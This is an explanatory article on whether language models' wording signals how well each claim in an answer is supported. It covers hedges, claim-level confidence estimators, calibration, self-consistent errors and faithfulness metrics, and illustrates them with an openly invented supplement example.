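# Whether a language model's wording shows how well each claim in an answer is supported

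## What could the wording of an answer tell a reader about its claims?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in prose. An answer longer than a sentence or two usually makes several claims, and these are seldom equally well supported. One may be settled fact while another is little better than a guess. Researchers who study how models express uncertainty ask, among other things, whether readers can tell from the wording how well each claim is supported.

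Here is an invented answer about an invented supplement, marovine:

> Marovine lowers LDL cholesterol. It shortens colds. It protects the liver against alcohol. It is safe to take with blood thinners.

Suppose that fourteen randomised trials have measured marovine's effect on cholesterol, and they agree. One trial, with 40 participants, found shorter colds. The liver result comes from mice. Nobody has ever tested marovine together with a blood thinner. The reader learns none of this from four short sentences in the same tone. A version that marks the differences might run:

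> Marovine lowers LDL cholesterol, as fourteen randomised trials have shown. It may shorten colds, but the only trial had 40 participants. It reduced liver damage from alcohol in mice; there are no results in people. Nobody has tested it with blood thinners, so the safety of that combination is unknown.

That version is 50 words long instead of 21, but someone with high cholesterol can now see that the effect is well supported, and someone with a cold can try the product without expecting much. Someone on warfarin knows to ask a pharmacist before taking it, which the original gave them no reason to do.

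A claim is one checkable statement within an answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) defines it similarly, as an independently verifiable unit of content, and other papers use the terms "assertion" or "atomic claim". Answers range from short ones with a single claim to long ones with several. One sentence can contain several claims, as in an example from *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) that states Amelia Earhart's nationality, profession and exact date of birth. A model could assign high confidence to the year of her birth but low confidence to the day.

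A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) lists "probably", "unlikely" and "think" as common hedges, but also "almost certain", so hedges vary considerably in strength. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) define a claim's decisiveness as the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would give to its being true, judging from the response alone. In their example, a model states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician, then adds that it thinks he was born in 1961 but isn't sure. The first claim is much more decisive than the second. Decisiveness can also fall without a hedge. For example, "the only trial had 40 participants" contains no "may" or "perhaps", but it makes a reader more careful.

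### Truth, model confidence and evidence strength

Wording could reflect a claim's truth, the model's confidence in it, or the strength of the evidence for it, which are often confused. Truth is whether the claim is correct. Model confidence is how strongly the model favours the claim. Researchers often estimate it by asking the model the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers contradict the first. Yona and colleagues generated twenty new answers per question. Evidence strength is how well research or records support the claim, regardless of the model's confidence.

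A claim's truth and the strength of its evidence do not always match. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) used a catalogue of 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them, and labelled nearly all of them as strongly supported before the reversal and false after it. A claim can also be true without formal support. The physician R. S. Braithwaite, in a JAMA essay that BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013) reproduces, points out that nobody has tested whether looking both ways before crossing a street saves pedestrians. For many other claims, nobody can yet say whether they are true. Tayebi Arasteh compiled 45,134 clinical claims and marked about two thirds of them as neither true nor false, mostly because they rested on a single trial or on a result that showed no clear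 effect. An honest answer about such claims can at most report how strong the evidence is.

A model can have high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a correct one. By the usual measure, a model that gives the same wrong birth year in all twenty repeats has full confidence. If its answers vary between two years, its confidence is lower, but the year it gives in a particular answer may still be right.

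The two things people most easily confuse are a model's confidence in a claim and the strength of the evidence for it. A model may give a different date of birth for a minor official on each attempt, even when a parish register puts the date beyond dispute. It may also be confident in a claim with little evidence behind it. If the training text repeated the small trial's headline often enough, the model might produce "marovine shortens colds" every time. That plain sentence would be faithful, in the sense that its decisiveness matches the model's confidence, but it would hide the fact that the only evidence is a trial of 40 people.

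*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that models should aim for faithfulness, which means that a model's output matches its own internal state. This is attainable in principle because the model has access to its internal state, while it often lacks access to the facts about the world. That is a good argument for factual questions with one clear answer, which are the paper's focus, but the paper sets aside long answers and contested claims. When the evidence is clear, the main thing left to communicate is whether the model has the answer right. For a question about a supplement, the evidence itself is patchy, and faithfulness does not address that.

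Research on human communication already makes this distinction. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) separate direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the knowledge behind it. When a coin has been tossed and covered, the direct uncertainty about heads is one half. If the person who supplied the coin might be a trickster, the doubt about whether to trust that "one half" is indirect uncertainty. In a courtroom, "beyond reasonable doubt" concerns the guilt of the accused, while a question about the forensic expert's competence concerns the evidence. Labels for the strength of evidence can also be misread. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category because the evidence linking them to cancer is equally convincing, but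 as van der Bles and colleagues note, the category doesn't show how large the danger is.

### "I am not sure" and "nobody knows"

Ordinary hedges work worst for the blood-thinner claim. A model may have high confidence that nobody has studied the combination, while there is no evidence on whether the combination is safe. "I'm not sure whether marovine is safe with blood thinners" would be misleading, because it suggests that an answer exists and that this particular model lacks it, so the reader goes off to search. A reader who sees "Nobody has tested this" learns that searching won't help and that the decision has to rest on something else.

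*‘I was a bit hasty … I was a young resident!’*, a study of medical residents, describes Renée Fox's three kinds of medical uncertainty: uncertainty from a doctor's own ignorance, uncertainty from the limits of medical knowledge, and uncertainty about which of the two is the cause. Listeners infer the reason for a doubt from small differences in phrasing. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) found that "I am 90% sure" leads people to think of a gap in the speaker's knowledge, while "I'd say there is a 90% chance" leads them to think of how often such things happen.

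Most tests of language models don't separate questions nobody can answer from questions the model itself can't answer. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, give the same credit for "abstention" in both cases. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating them in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*. They gave 18 models, most of them from 2025, more than 3,500 questions and told them to label each failure as a problem with the question or a limit of the model. Many models were far better at recognising problems with the question than their own limits. On knowledge questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 at recognising questions without a unique answer and 29 at recognising its own limits, on a measure that rewards correct detections and penalises false alarms. In the supplement case, a model that mistook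 its own ignorance for a problem with the question would say "nobody knows" when the answer could be found in a library.

However, the unanswerable questions in that test only loosely resemble questions that no one has studied. Most are ambiguous or lack a necessary detail. Some come from a dataset introduced by *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), where "no scientific consensus" is only one of five reasons why a question has no certain answer, along with matters of taste and speculation about the future. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) likewise groups open questions with subjective ones and ones based on false assumptions. A model could do well on all of these and still be poor at saying that a trial has never taken place.

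Human experts can also use wording that obscures how well a claim is supported. In the essay that BMJ reproduces, Braithwaite objected to the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest", which he found 3,055 times in the medical database MEDLINE. It can mean that studies have shown no benefit, that the studies are inconclusive, or that benefits and risks nearly balance, and a patient should act differently in each case. He wanted doctors to drop the phrase and say which they meant. In April 2020 the World Health Organization announced that there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected from a second infection. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* observes that readers could take this to mean either that researchers had looked for evidence and found none or that nobody had looked yet.

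"Nobody has tested it" is also a claim, and it can be false. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a 2026 review, distinguishes "not identified by our search", "not reported in an identified study" and "testable but not yet tested". It also dates its search, so that a single earlier paper would prove the statement wrong. By that standard, the last sentence of the marovine rewrite is a little bold, and it is safe only because the example stipulates the facts. A model in ordinary use could seldom say more than "I know of no study". The same problem arises when software checks a model's claims against a database. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) separates "contradicted" from "unsupported" and warns that an unsupported claim may be either a true fact missing from the records or a fluent falsehood.

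### Why one warning for the whole answer is not enough

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its claims that are true. If a model is well calibrated, about seventy of a hundred claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate the better claims from the worse. Scores can be well calibrated without discriminating. In the 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help a reader decide which answer to trust.

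The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the studies that the same paper reviews, models' confidence scores on realistic factual questions mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. The measure works equally well with decisiveness as the score, and with "well supported" and "weakly supported" in place of true and false. Within a single answer, it measures how well the wording separates the stronger claims from the weaker ones, which is called within-answer discrimination. In the first marovine answer, every claim has about the same decisiveness, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

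If the answer also ended with "AI can make mistakes. Please consult a doctor," a reader who took the warning seriously would trust all four claims somewhat less, including the cholesterol claim, but still couldn't tell from the wording which claims were better supported. Putting "may" into every sentence has the same effect.

A single confidence score for the whole answer fails for a similar reason. A score of 0.6 could describe four claims at 0.6 each, or two near-certain claims and two that are probably wrong. Averaging can also make the model look better calibrated than it is, because overconfidence in one claim can cancel underconfidence in another. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) found that calibration in seven models was generally worse for single claims than for whole answers. For biographies by Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the typical gap between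 confidence and accuracy was 5.6 percentage points for whole answers and 10.0 for single claims, even with the best method tested.

When an answer is wrong, the error is often in a single detail. When Google presented its chatbot Bard in February 2023, a demonstration answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had photographed such planets nearly two decades earlier, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. A disclaimer under the answer would not have identified the word "first" as the error. Goren and colleagues observe that "has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been both informative and correct.

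### Signals other than hedges

Their repair makes the claim match its support without using a hedge. The table shows several ways to do this, using the invented claim about colds.

| Signal | Wording | What the reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Marovine may shorten colds. | Whether the doubt lies in the research or in the model |
| Kind of evidence | In one trial with 40 participants, marovine shortened colds. | Whether the model has described the trial correctly |
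| Citation | Marovine shortens colds (Harrow 2019, an invented reference). | How good the study is, without looking it up |
| Less specific claim | Researchers have studied marovine as a cold remedy. | What they found |
| Omission | (nothing) | That there was anything to leave out |

Naming the kind of evidence best tells readers how strong the evidence is, provided that the description is more specific than "studies show". *New directions in biomedical text annotation*, a 2006 scheme for labelling sentences in scientific papers, rates evidence separately from certainty. It ranks a mention of "previous experiments" without a citation only one step above no evidence. An explicit citation ranks higher because a reader can follow it. But a citation to a weak study looks just like a citation to a strong one, and adding it to an unhedged claim such as "marovine shortens colds" may even make the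 claim seem firmer than it is.

Making a claim less specific changes the claim itself until the support is sufficient. A model that is unsure of the day can still write "Earhart was born in 1897" without hedging. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) also adjusts the precision of each claim instead of accepting or rejecting the answer as a whole. In tests on five models, Goren and colleagues found that replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones gave a better balance between errors and retained information than deleting them. The method suits dates and places better than the supplement example, where the vaguer statement about colds is true but nearly useless.

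Leaving a claim out is the easiest option, and for a doubtful detail in a biography it usually does no harm. Leaving out the claim about blood thinners would do harm. Deleting "it is safe to take with blood thinners" removes a dangerous assurance, but a reader on warfarin would then see three benefits and no mention of the drug, and would still have no reason to ask whether the combination is safe.

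## How can confidence in each claim of a long answer be estimated?

To compare a claim's wording with the model's confidence in it, researchers need a number for that confidence, which a chatbot's answer doesn't include. They usually split the answer into claims and then estimate the model's confidence in each. To find out whether that confidence is justified, they check each claim against a reference such as Wikipedia.

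A language model usually splits the answer into claims. Suppose an answer about the invented supplement marovine says "It shortens colds and protects the liver against alcohol". The model should produce "Marovine shortens colds" and "Marovine protects the liver against alcohol", replacing "it" with the name so that each claim makes sense on its own.

To check each claim, software retrieves passages about it, and a judge model decides whether they support it. Most such systems assume that the passages agree. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its worked example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, which gives the claim a 0.32 probability of being true. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises that probability to 0.59, so the claim goes from probably false to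 probably true.

"Supported" also means only that some passage backs the claim, so the label is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is. For example, a web page repeating the headline of the 40-person trial could be enough to mark "marovine shortens colds" as supported.

### Four families of estimator

*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for estimating confidence into four families, based on whether they use similarity between answers, token probabilities, the model's own statements, or the internal workings of the network.

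**Agreement across answers.** A researcher can estimate confidence in a claim by repeating the question and measuring how often the answers support the claim. The answers can differ because the model chooses its words with some randomness. Suppose that of 20 new answers, 12 support "marovine shortens colds", 3 contradict it and 5 don't mention colds. The confidence is 12/20 = 0.60 if the researcher counts every answer, or 12/15 = 0.80 if they leave out the 5 that don't mention colds.

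**Token probabilities.** A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a claim's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, multiplying them gives the claim a score of 0.36. Multiplying gives long claims low scores just for being long, so researchers often use an average instead, such as the geometric mean, which is 0.71 here. But *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) points out that these are probabilities of a particular wording. The model might have assigned 0.5 to "shortens" and 0.4 to "reduces", which would have begun the phrase "reduces the length of colds". It would then have been mostly undecided between two ways of making the same claim.

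**The model's stated number.** The researcher shows the model the claim and asks it to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. A rating of 9 counts as 0.9. In a variant called P(True), the researcher asks whether the claim is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. The two methods can give different results for the same model and claim, such as 0.7 from the rating and 0.97 from P(True).

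A **probe** is a small, separate classifier that turns a language model's hidden states into a score. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token as it processes text. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 0.9 and 0.4, and training the probe had given them weights of 2 and −1. The weighted sum is 1.4, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−1.4), turns into 0.80. Real hidden states are much longer. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has 5,120 numbers per token in each layer. Probes are fast, but they require access to the model's hidden states and a set of labelled examples. The score's meaning depends on those labels, which could record truth, agreement between answers or evidence strength.

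### Why a calibrated answer can contain miscalibrated claims

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* defines calibration for single claims. Let *y* be 1 if a claim *c* is true and 0 if it is false, and let *f*(*c*) be the confidence in it. The model is calibrated at the level of claims if

P(*y* = 1 | *f*(*c*) = β) = β for every β between 0 and 1.

Setting β = 0.7 gives the earlier example of seventy true claims in a hundred. For a whole answer, the paper replaces *y* with the share of the answer's claims that are true. The confidence in the answer can be the average of the confidence in each claim.

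Suppose every answer from a model contains four claims, two with a confidence of 0.9 and two with 0.5, so the average confidence is always 0.7. If 70% of the 0.9 claims and 70% of the 0.5 claims are true, then on average 70% of an answer's claims are true, and the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated for whole answers. Yet the model is overconfident by 0.2 in half its claims and underconfident by 0.2 in the other half.

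Researchers usually summarize such gaps with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort claims into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and add up these differences, weighting each by the bin's share of the claims. In the example, the error is 0 for whole answers and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20 for claims. The example's confidence scores also don't help in choosing between claims, since a claim at 0.9 is no more likely to be true than one at 0.5.

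### How the estimators compare

The atomic calibration paper tested seven open models that were current in 2024, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models wrote biographies and answered questions on other topics, and GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. Agreement across twenty answers usually ranked true claims above false ones better than the models' own judgements did, but it wasn't always the best calibrated. On LongFact, a set of questions covering 38 topics, the calibration error of Llama 3 8B was 3.5 percentage points for the stated number and 8.5 for agreement. On biographies, the error was 26.8 points for the stated number and the 10.0 already mentioned for agreement. Combining the two reduced the error on biographies to 4.1 points.

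Answers that don't mention a claim still help in estimating confidence in it. When the paper left them out, the AUROC for Llama 3 8B's biographies fell from 0.83 to 0.64. This is probably because a model often invents a detail once and never produces it again. The other answers rarely contradict such a detail, so the only warning is that they don't mention it.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4, on biographies and on scientific and geographical topics. The best scoring method in each test had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. Checking whether each resampled answer supports the claim came within 0.01 of the best AUROC in every test, and using more than five resampled answers barely improved the results. The models' stated confidence did worse. Scores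 of this quality are already useful for editing. Removing the less certain half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%.

Resampling is slow, however. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict its result from a single answer. They gave 20,000 prompts to Qwen3-14B, generated twenty extra answers for each, and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether each extra answer supported, contradicted or didn't mention each claim in the original. The label for a claim was the share of contradictions among the answers that either supported or contradicted it. With the 3 contradictions and 12 supporting answers in the marovine example, it would be 3/15 = 0.20. They repeated this for four other open models, training a new probe for each, and the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.94.

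The table shows some of their results for Qwen3-14B beside the 2024 results for Llama 3 8B. The second column shows how well each method separates true claims from false ones. The third shows how well each method predicts whether the model's other answers will mostly contradict a claim. An asterisk marks a method that gave every claim in an answer the same score.

| Method | AUROC for truth, Llama 3 8B biographies (2024) | AUROC for contradiction, Qwen3-14B (2026) | False claims left after removing the most uncertain fifth, Qwen3-14B |
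|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.831 | 0.808* | 16.1% |
| Token probabilities | not tested | 0.603 | 15.2% |
| Stated number | 0.711 | 0.593* | 16.4% |
| P(True) | 0.745 | 0.526* | 16.8% |
| Probe | not tested | 0.939 | 10.5% |

The 0.939 measures only how well the probe predicts the model's disagreement with itself. The last column is a better test. Five annotators checked 2,000 of the claims against outside sources and found 18.6% of them false. Removing the fifth that the probe rated most uncertain lowered the share of false claims to 10.5%. So the probe helps to find errors, and it helped more than the other methods did, although agreement would probably have done better if it had scored each claim separately. P(True) failed because Qwen3-14B answered "True" for 93.8% of the claims.

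The agreement row also shows a problem with AUROC as most of these studies report it. The method gives every claim in an answer the same score, so its within-answer discrimination is 0.5, which is chance level. Its AUROC still reached 0.808 because the calculation also compares claims from different answers, and some answers contain many more contradicted claims than others. Those comparisons don't help a reader judge which claims in a single answer are better supported.

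Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, distinguish macro-AUROC, which pools all answers, from micro-AUROC, which compares only units within the same answer. They also avoid using a model to judge answers by setting tasks such as matrix multiplication, where each number in the output has one correct value. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Confidence scores often failed to separate right numbers from wrong ones, even when they worked better for whole rows. Reasoning before the answer made the models more accurate but made their confidence scores worse at ranking correct output above incorrect output. These results may not carry over to factual claims, such as those in a biography, because the tasks are so different, but they are a reason to distrust AUROC scores pooled across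 answers.

### Errors that the model repeats every time

If confidence is measured by agreement between repeated answers, a model that makes the same mistake every time looks completely certain of it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They asked models short questions from science and trivia quizzes and collected fifteen more answers to each question a model got wrong. They counted an error as self-consistent if all fifteen meant the same as the original answer. Among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. As models of this kind improve, resampling therefore misses a larger share of their remaining errors.

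They then tested whether other estimators could catch these errors. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (semantic entropy) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on correct and incorrect answers | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The agreement method's performance collapses almost by definition, because the test included only errors on which all the answers agreed. The drop in the other rows is more informative. Even using the hidden states, which contain far more information than the text, it is harder to tell repeated errors from correct answers than to tell varying errors from correct answers.

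The human check by Zhang and colleagues shows roughly how common such errors are in long answers. Of the 2,000 claims, 1,562 had contradiction rates below 0.2, and 5.8% of those were false. That is about 91 errors, a quarter of all the errors the annotators found. The probe has the same weakness, because its training labels treat a claim that the model never contradicts as certain.

A second model can help because it may not share the first model's errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on another model's hidden states, the 0.79 in the table rose to 0.87. A second model should help less with mistakes that are common on the web, since both models may have learned them from the same pages.

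### Do these methods only cluster a model's outputs?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this failure is built into the whole approach, and that mainstream uncertainty estimation is "just unsupervised clustering". Their clearest example is semantic entropy, which sorts resampled answers into groups with the same meaning and computes −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. If 18 of 20 answers give Amelia Earhart's birth year as 1897 and two give 1898, the result is 0.33, and if all 20 agree, it is 0, regardless of which year is correct.

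They also found that different methods flag different questions. On a set of science questions, they compared the 10% that semantic entropy rated most uncertain with the 10% that P(True) rated most uncertain. Only about 15% of the questions in one group were also in the other. This makes it hard to speak of a single confidence that the model has in a claim, because a sentence that looks too assertive by one method may look fine by another.

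Critics are right that agreement measures consistency and doesn't check claims against the facts, but consistency can still predict truth. Bouchard and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80 from comparisons with Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues reply that easy cases dominate such averages, while the confident errors that do the most damage go undetected. They want researchers to report how many errors a method catches when it raises almost no false alarms on correct answers. That seems like the right measure for a safety system, and a method with a good average can still do poorly on it.

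They also consider the objection that uncertainty scores are supposed to measure a model's belief, so a high score for an error the model always repeats is accurate. They answer that this kind of accuracy doesn't help someone who relies on the score to avoid errors. Both points hold, for different uses. Agreement is a sensible, if imperfect, way to test faithfulness, meaning whether the wording matches the model's confidence. But it would be a mistake to tell a patient that a claim is probably true because the model made it twenty times.

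The argument is weaker for P(True), which doesn't compare answers. Chen and colleagues call it clustering because hidden states with high scores form a separate group from those with low scores, but we would expect the same of almost any score computed from hidden states. They exempt probes trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect, because the labels add information from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues' probe is not exempt by that standard, because they trained it on agreement.

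### What goes wrong in splitting

All of this assumes that the researcher's list matches the claims the model made. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* found an error rate of 6.4% in a manual check of 30 samples, counting both bad splits and wrong verdicts. A manual review of 30 splits for *WiCE* (2023), a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, was less reassuring, as five had lost a clause from the middle of the sentence and four had lost details.

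*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context should count as a fault only if restoring it would change the verdict. For example, removing "in mice" from "it reduced liver damage from alcohol in mice" turns a well-supported claim into an unsupported one. Removing the laboratory's name from a sentence about the same study probably wouldn't change the verdict.

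*Molecular Facts* (2024) warns that keeping too much context in a claim also causes problems, because the claim can then fail over a minor detail. For example, "In a trial with 40 participants, marovine shortened colds" would count as false if the trial had 41. *TriQua* (2026) tries to avoid choosing between too little and too much context by storing a simple core statement with its qualifiers attached. However, the splitting model sometimes attaches a qualifier to another qualifier instead of the core, and this happens more often in long, abstract sentences.

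Splitting can also produce claims that are hardly worth checking. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that if researchers treat everything in an answer as checkable, they will also check examples and hypothetical cases, and may unfairly mark the model down for them. Trivial claims have the opposite effect. In biographies, "she is famous" appears in many answers and is seldom wrong, so it scores high on both agreement and accuracy. If an answer has four specific claims and two are false, adding four true but trivial claims raises its accuracy from 50% to 75%. It can also raise the AUROC, because "she is famous" is easy to tell from an invented date, but readers need help telling correct dates from invented ones.

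Splitting an answer into claims can remove its hedges, which is the most serious loss for the study of wording. A splitter may turn "marovine may shorten colds" into "marovine shortens colds", and the fact-checker can then mark the model down for a claim it never made. It also becomes unclear whether other answers agree with the claim, because one judge might count "may shorten colds" in another answer as support for the unhedged version and a stricter judge might not. Decisiveness has to be scored from the original sentence, since a hedged answer would look as decisive as an unhedged one in the list of claims. Developers need to take the same care when they use claim-level confidence to train models to hedge.

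## How is the wording of each claim compared with its confidence?

Once researchers have a confidence score for each claim, they need a number for its wording, so that they can compare the two. Yona and colleagues introduced the measure that most later studies use. For an answer with *n* claims,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |*d*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

where *d*ᵢ is the decisiveness of claim *i* and *c*ᵢ is the model's confidence in it. The score is 1 if the two are equal for every claim. Sounding too certain lowers it as much as sounding too doubtful by the same amount.

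Suppose a model's confidence in the four marovine claims is 0.95 for cholesterol, 0.70 for colds, 0.45 for the liver and 0.30 for blood thinners. The original answer states all four without hedging, so each has a decisiveness of 1. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.05, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.70, which average 0.40, so the faithfulness is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

Now suppose the model puts the same hedge in every sentence, and readers take that hedge to mean 60%. The average gap falls to 0.225, and faithfulness rises to 0.775. Average decisiveness and average confidence are both 0.60, but readers still can't tell which claim is the weak one. Graded wording, with a different hedge for each claim, does show this, and it scores 0.975.

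| Wording | Decisiveness of the four claims | Faithfulness | Within-answer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flat | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Same hedge everywhere | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.5 |
| Graded | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.975 | 1 |
| Graded in the wrong order | 0.5, 0.55, 0.65, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |

The AUROC is the chance that the wording ranks one of the model's two higher-confidence claims (cholesterol and colds) above one of its two lower-confidence claims. In the last row, the wording would lead a reader to trust the blood-thinner claim most and the cholesterol claim least. That wording still scores 0.10 higher than the flat answer because its numbers stay near the middle, so they are never very far from the model's confidence.

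### How a judge model scores the wording

Asking readers how likely thousands of claims sound is expensive, so researchers use a language model instead. Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model. They prompted it to extract each claim from an answer and rate how likely the claim seemed, judging only from the answer. In one of the prompt's examples about the television series *Criminal Minds*, an answer that began "I think" and named one episode received 0.8. In another, an answer that named "either the first or second episode" counted as two claims, each rated 0.5.

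To check the judge, they inserted hedges such as "highly likely" into 100 answers. They then compared its average score for each hedge with a survey in which people had assigned probabilities to the same phrases. The two generally agreed, but averages can hide large errors in individual scores. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 300 answers but correlated the individual scores with the survey. The original setup reached a correlation of only 0.21 and a rank correlation of 0.06. With a new prompt and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, these rose to 0.67 and 0.64. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) raised them to 0.88 and 0.87 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

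Current judges read hedges in short answers fairly well but do worse on longer texts. When Gani and colleagues compared the same judge with human ratings of 759 longer texts, the correlation was 0.63 and the rank correlation was 0.53. The judge's score was typically off by about 0.19, enough to confuse the colds claim, at 0.7, with the liver claim, at 0.5, in the graded answer. Each whole text had one rating, so the test doesn't show how well the judge scores separate claims within an answer.

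*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.92 between GPT-5's labels and the researchers' own for 100 answers. This test was easier because the answers came from a model the researchers had trained to use nine fixed hedges, and their labels followed the same kind of table that had set those hedges, in which "possible" means a confidence between 0.40 and 0.55 and "very likely" means 0.80 to 0.90.

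People hedge with far more than nine phrases. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) object that the survey behind the earlier checks covers only 18 phrases. They had four models write sentences with varied hedges and collected 50,000 human ratings of 10,000 of them. On held-out sentences, GPT-5 with the prompt from Yona and colleagues typically differed from the human ratings by 17 points out of 100. A small model trained on human ratings differed by 7 and cost almost nothing to run.

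The improvement is real, but Tao and colleagues discarded about three quarters of the ratings because they differed too much from those of their most careful raters. This left the sentences on which people agreed most. As they point out, a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70%, and a decisiveness of 0.5 would match neither reading.

The prompts also instruct the judges to pay special attention to hedges, so the judges may overlook other wording that makes a sentence less decisive. "In one trial with 40 participants, marovine shortened colds" contains no hedge, so a judge might score it close to 1, although a careful reader would not. Statements about missing evidence are also hard to score. The prompt that Gani and colleagues used assigns 1.0 to "not enough information". That score makes sense if the claim is that information is lacking, but if the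 claim on the researcher's list is "marovine is safe with blood thinners", the same words should give it a low score.

### The confidence side is no firmer

Faithfulness also depends on how the researcher estimates confidence. In the earlier example, 12 of 20 new answers support the claim about colds, 3 contradict it and 5 don't mention colds. The formula in the 2024 paper subtracts only the contradictions, which gives a confidence of 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues count an answer that doesn't mention colds as half a contradiction, which gives 0.725. The faithfulness of the flat sentence "marovine shortens colds" equals the confidence in each case.

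Confidence estimates differ even more when they come from different kinds of estimator. Gani and colleagues scored each step of the reasoning that models write before they answer, using three estimators. One combined token probabilities with hidden states, one used token probabilities alone, and one had the model continue from the same point ten times and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, average decisiveness on very hard expert questions was 0.55, while average confidence was 0.82, 0.61 or 0.70, depending on the estimator. By these estimates, the model's wording ranged from about right to much too cautious.

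Part of this depends on how the confidence score is scaled. The score based on token probabilities alone has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divided it by 8 and capped it at 1. Dividing by 10 instead would have lowered most of the confidence scores and changed the model's measured faithfulness, even with the same wording. The order of the claims would have stayed the same, apart from any ties at the cap, which is a good reason to look at the ranking as well as the gaps.

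### From single answers to a score for a model

The simplest score for a model is its average faithfulness over many answers. If a model always sounds certain, this score equals its average confidence, so a model that mostly gets easy questions will score well even though its wording never shows when its confidence is low. For example, if a model has a confidence of 0.95 in 900 answers and 0.35 in another 100, and states all of them flatly, its average faithfulness is 0.89.

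Yona and colleagues therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, average the faithfulness within each bin, then average the bin averages with equal weight. In the example, only two bins contain answers, and their average is 0.65. A model that is always decisive scores 0.5 when all ten bins are filled evenly.

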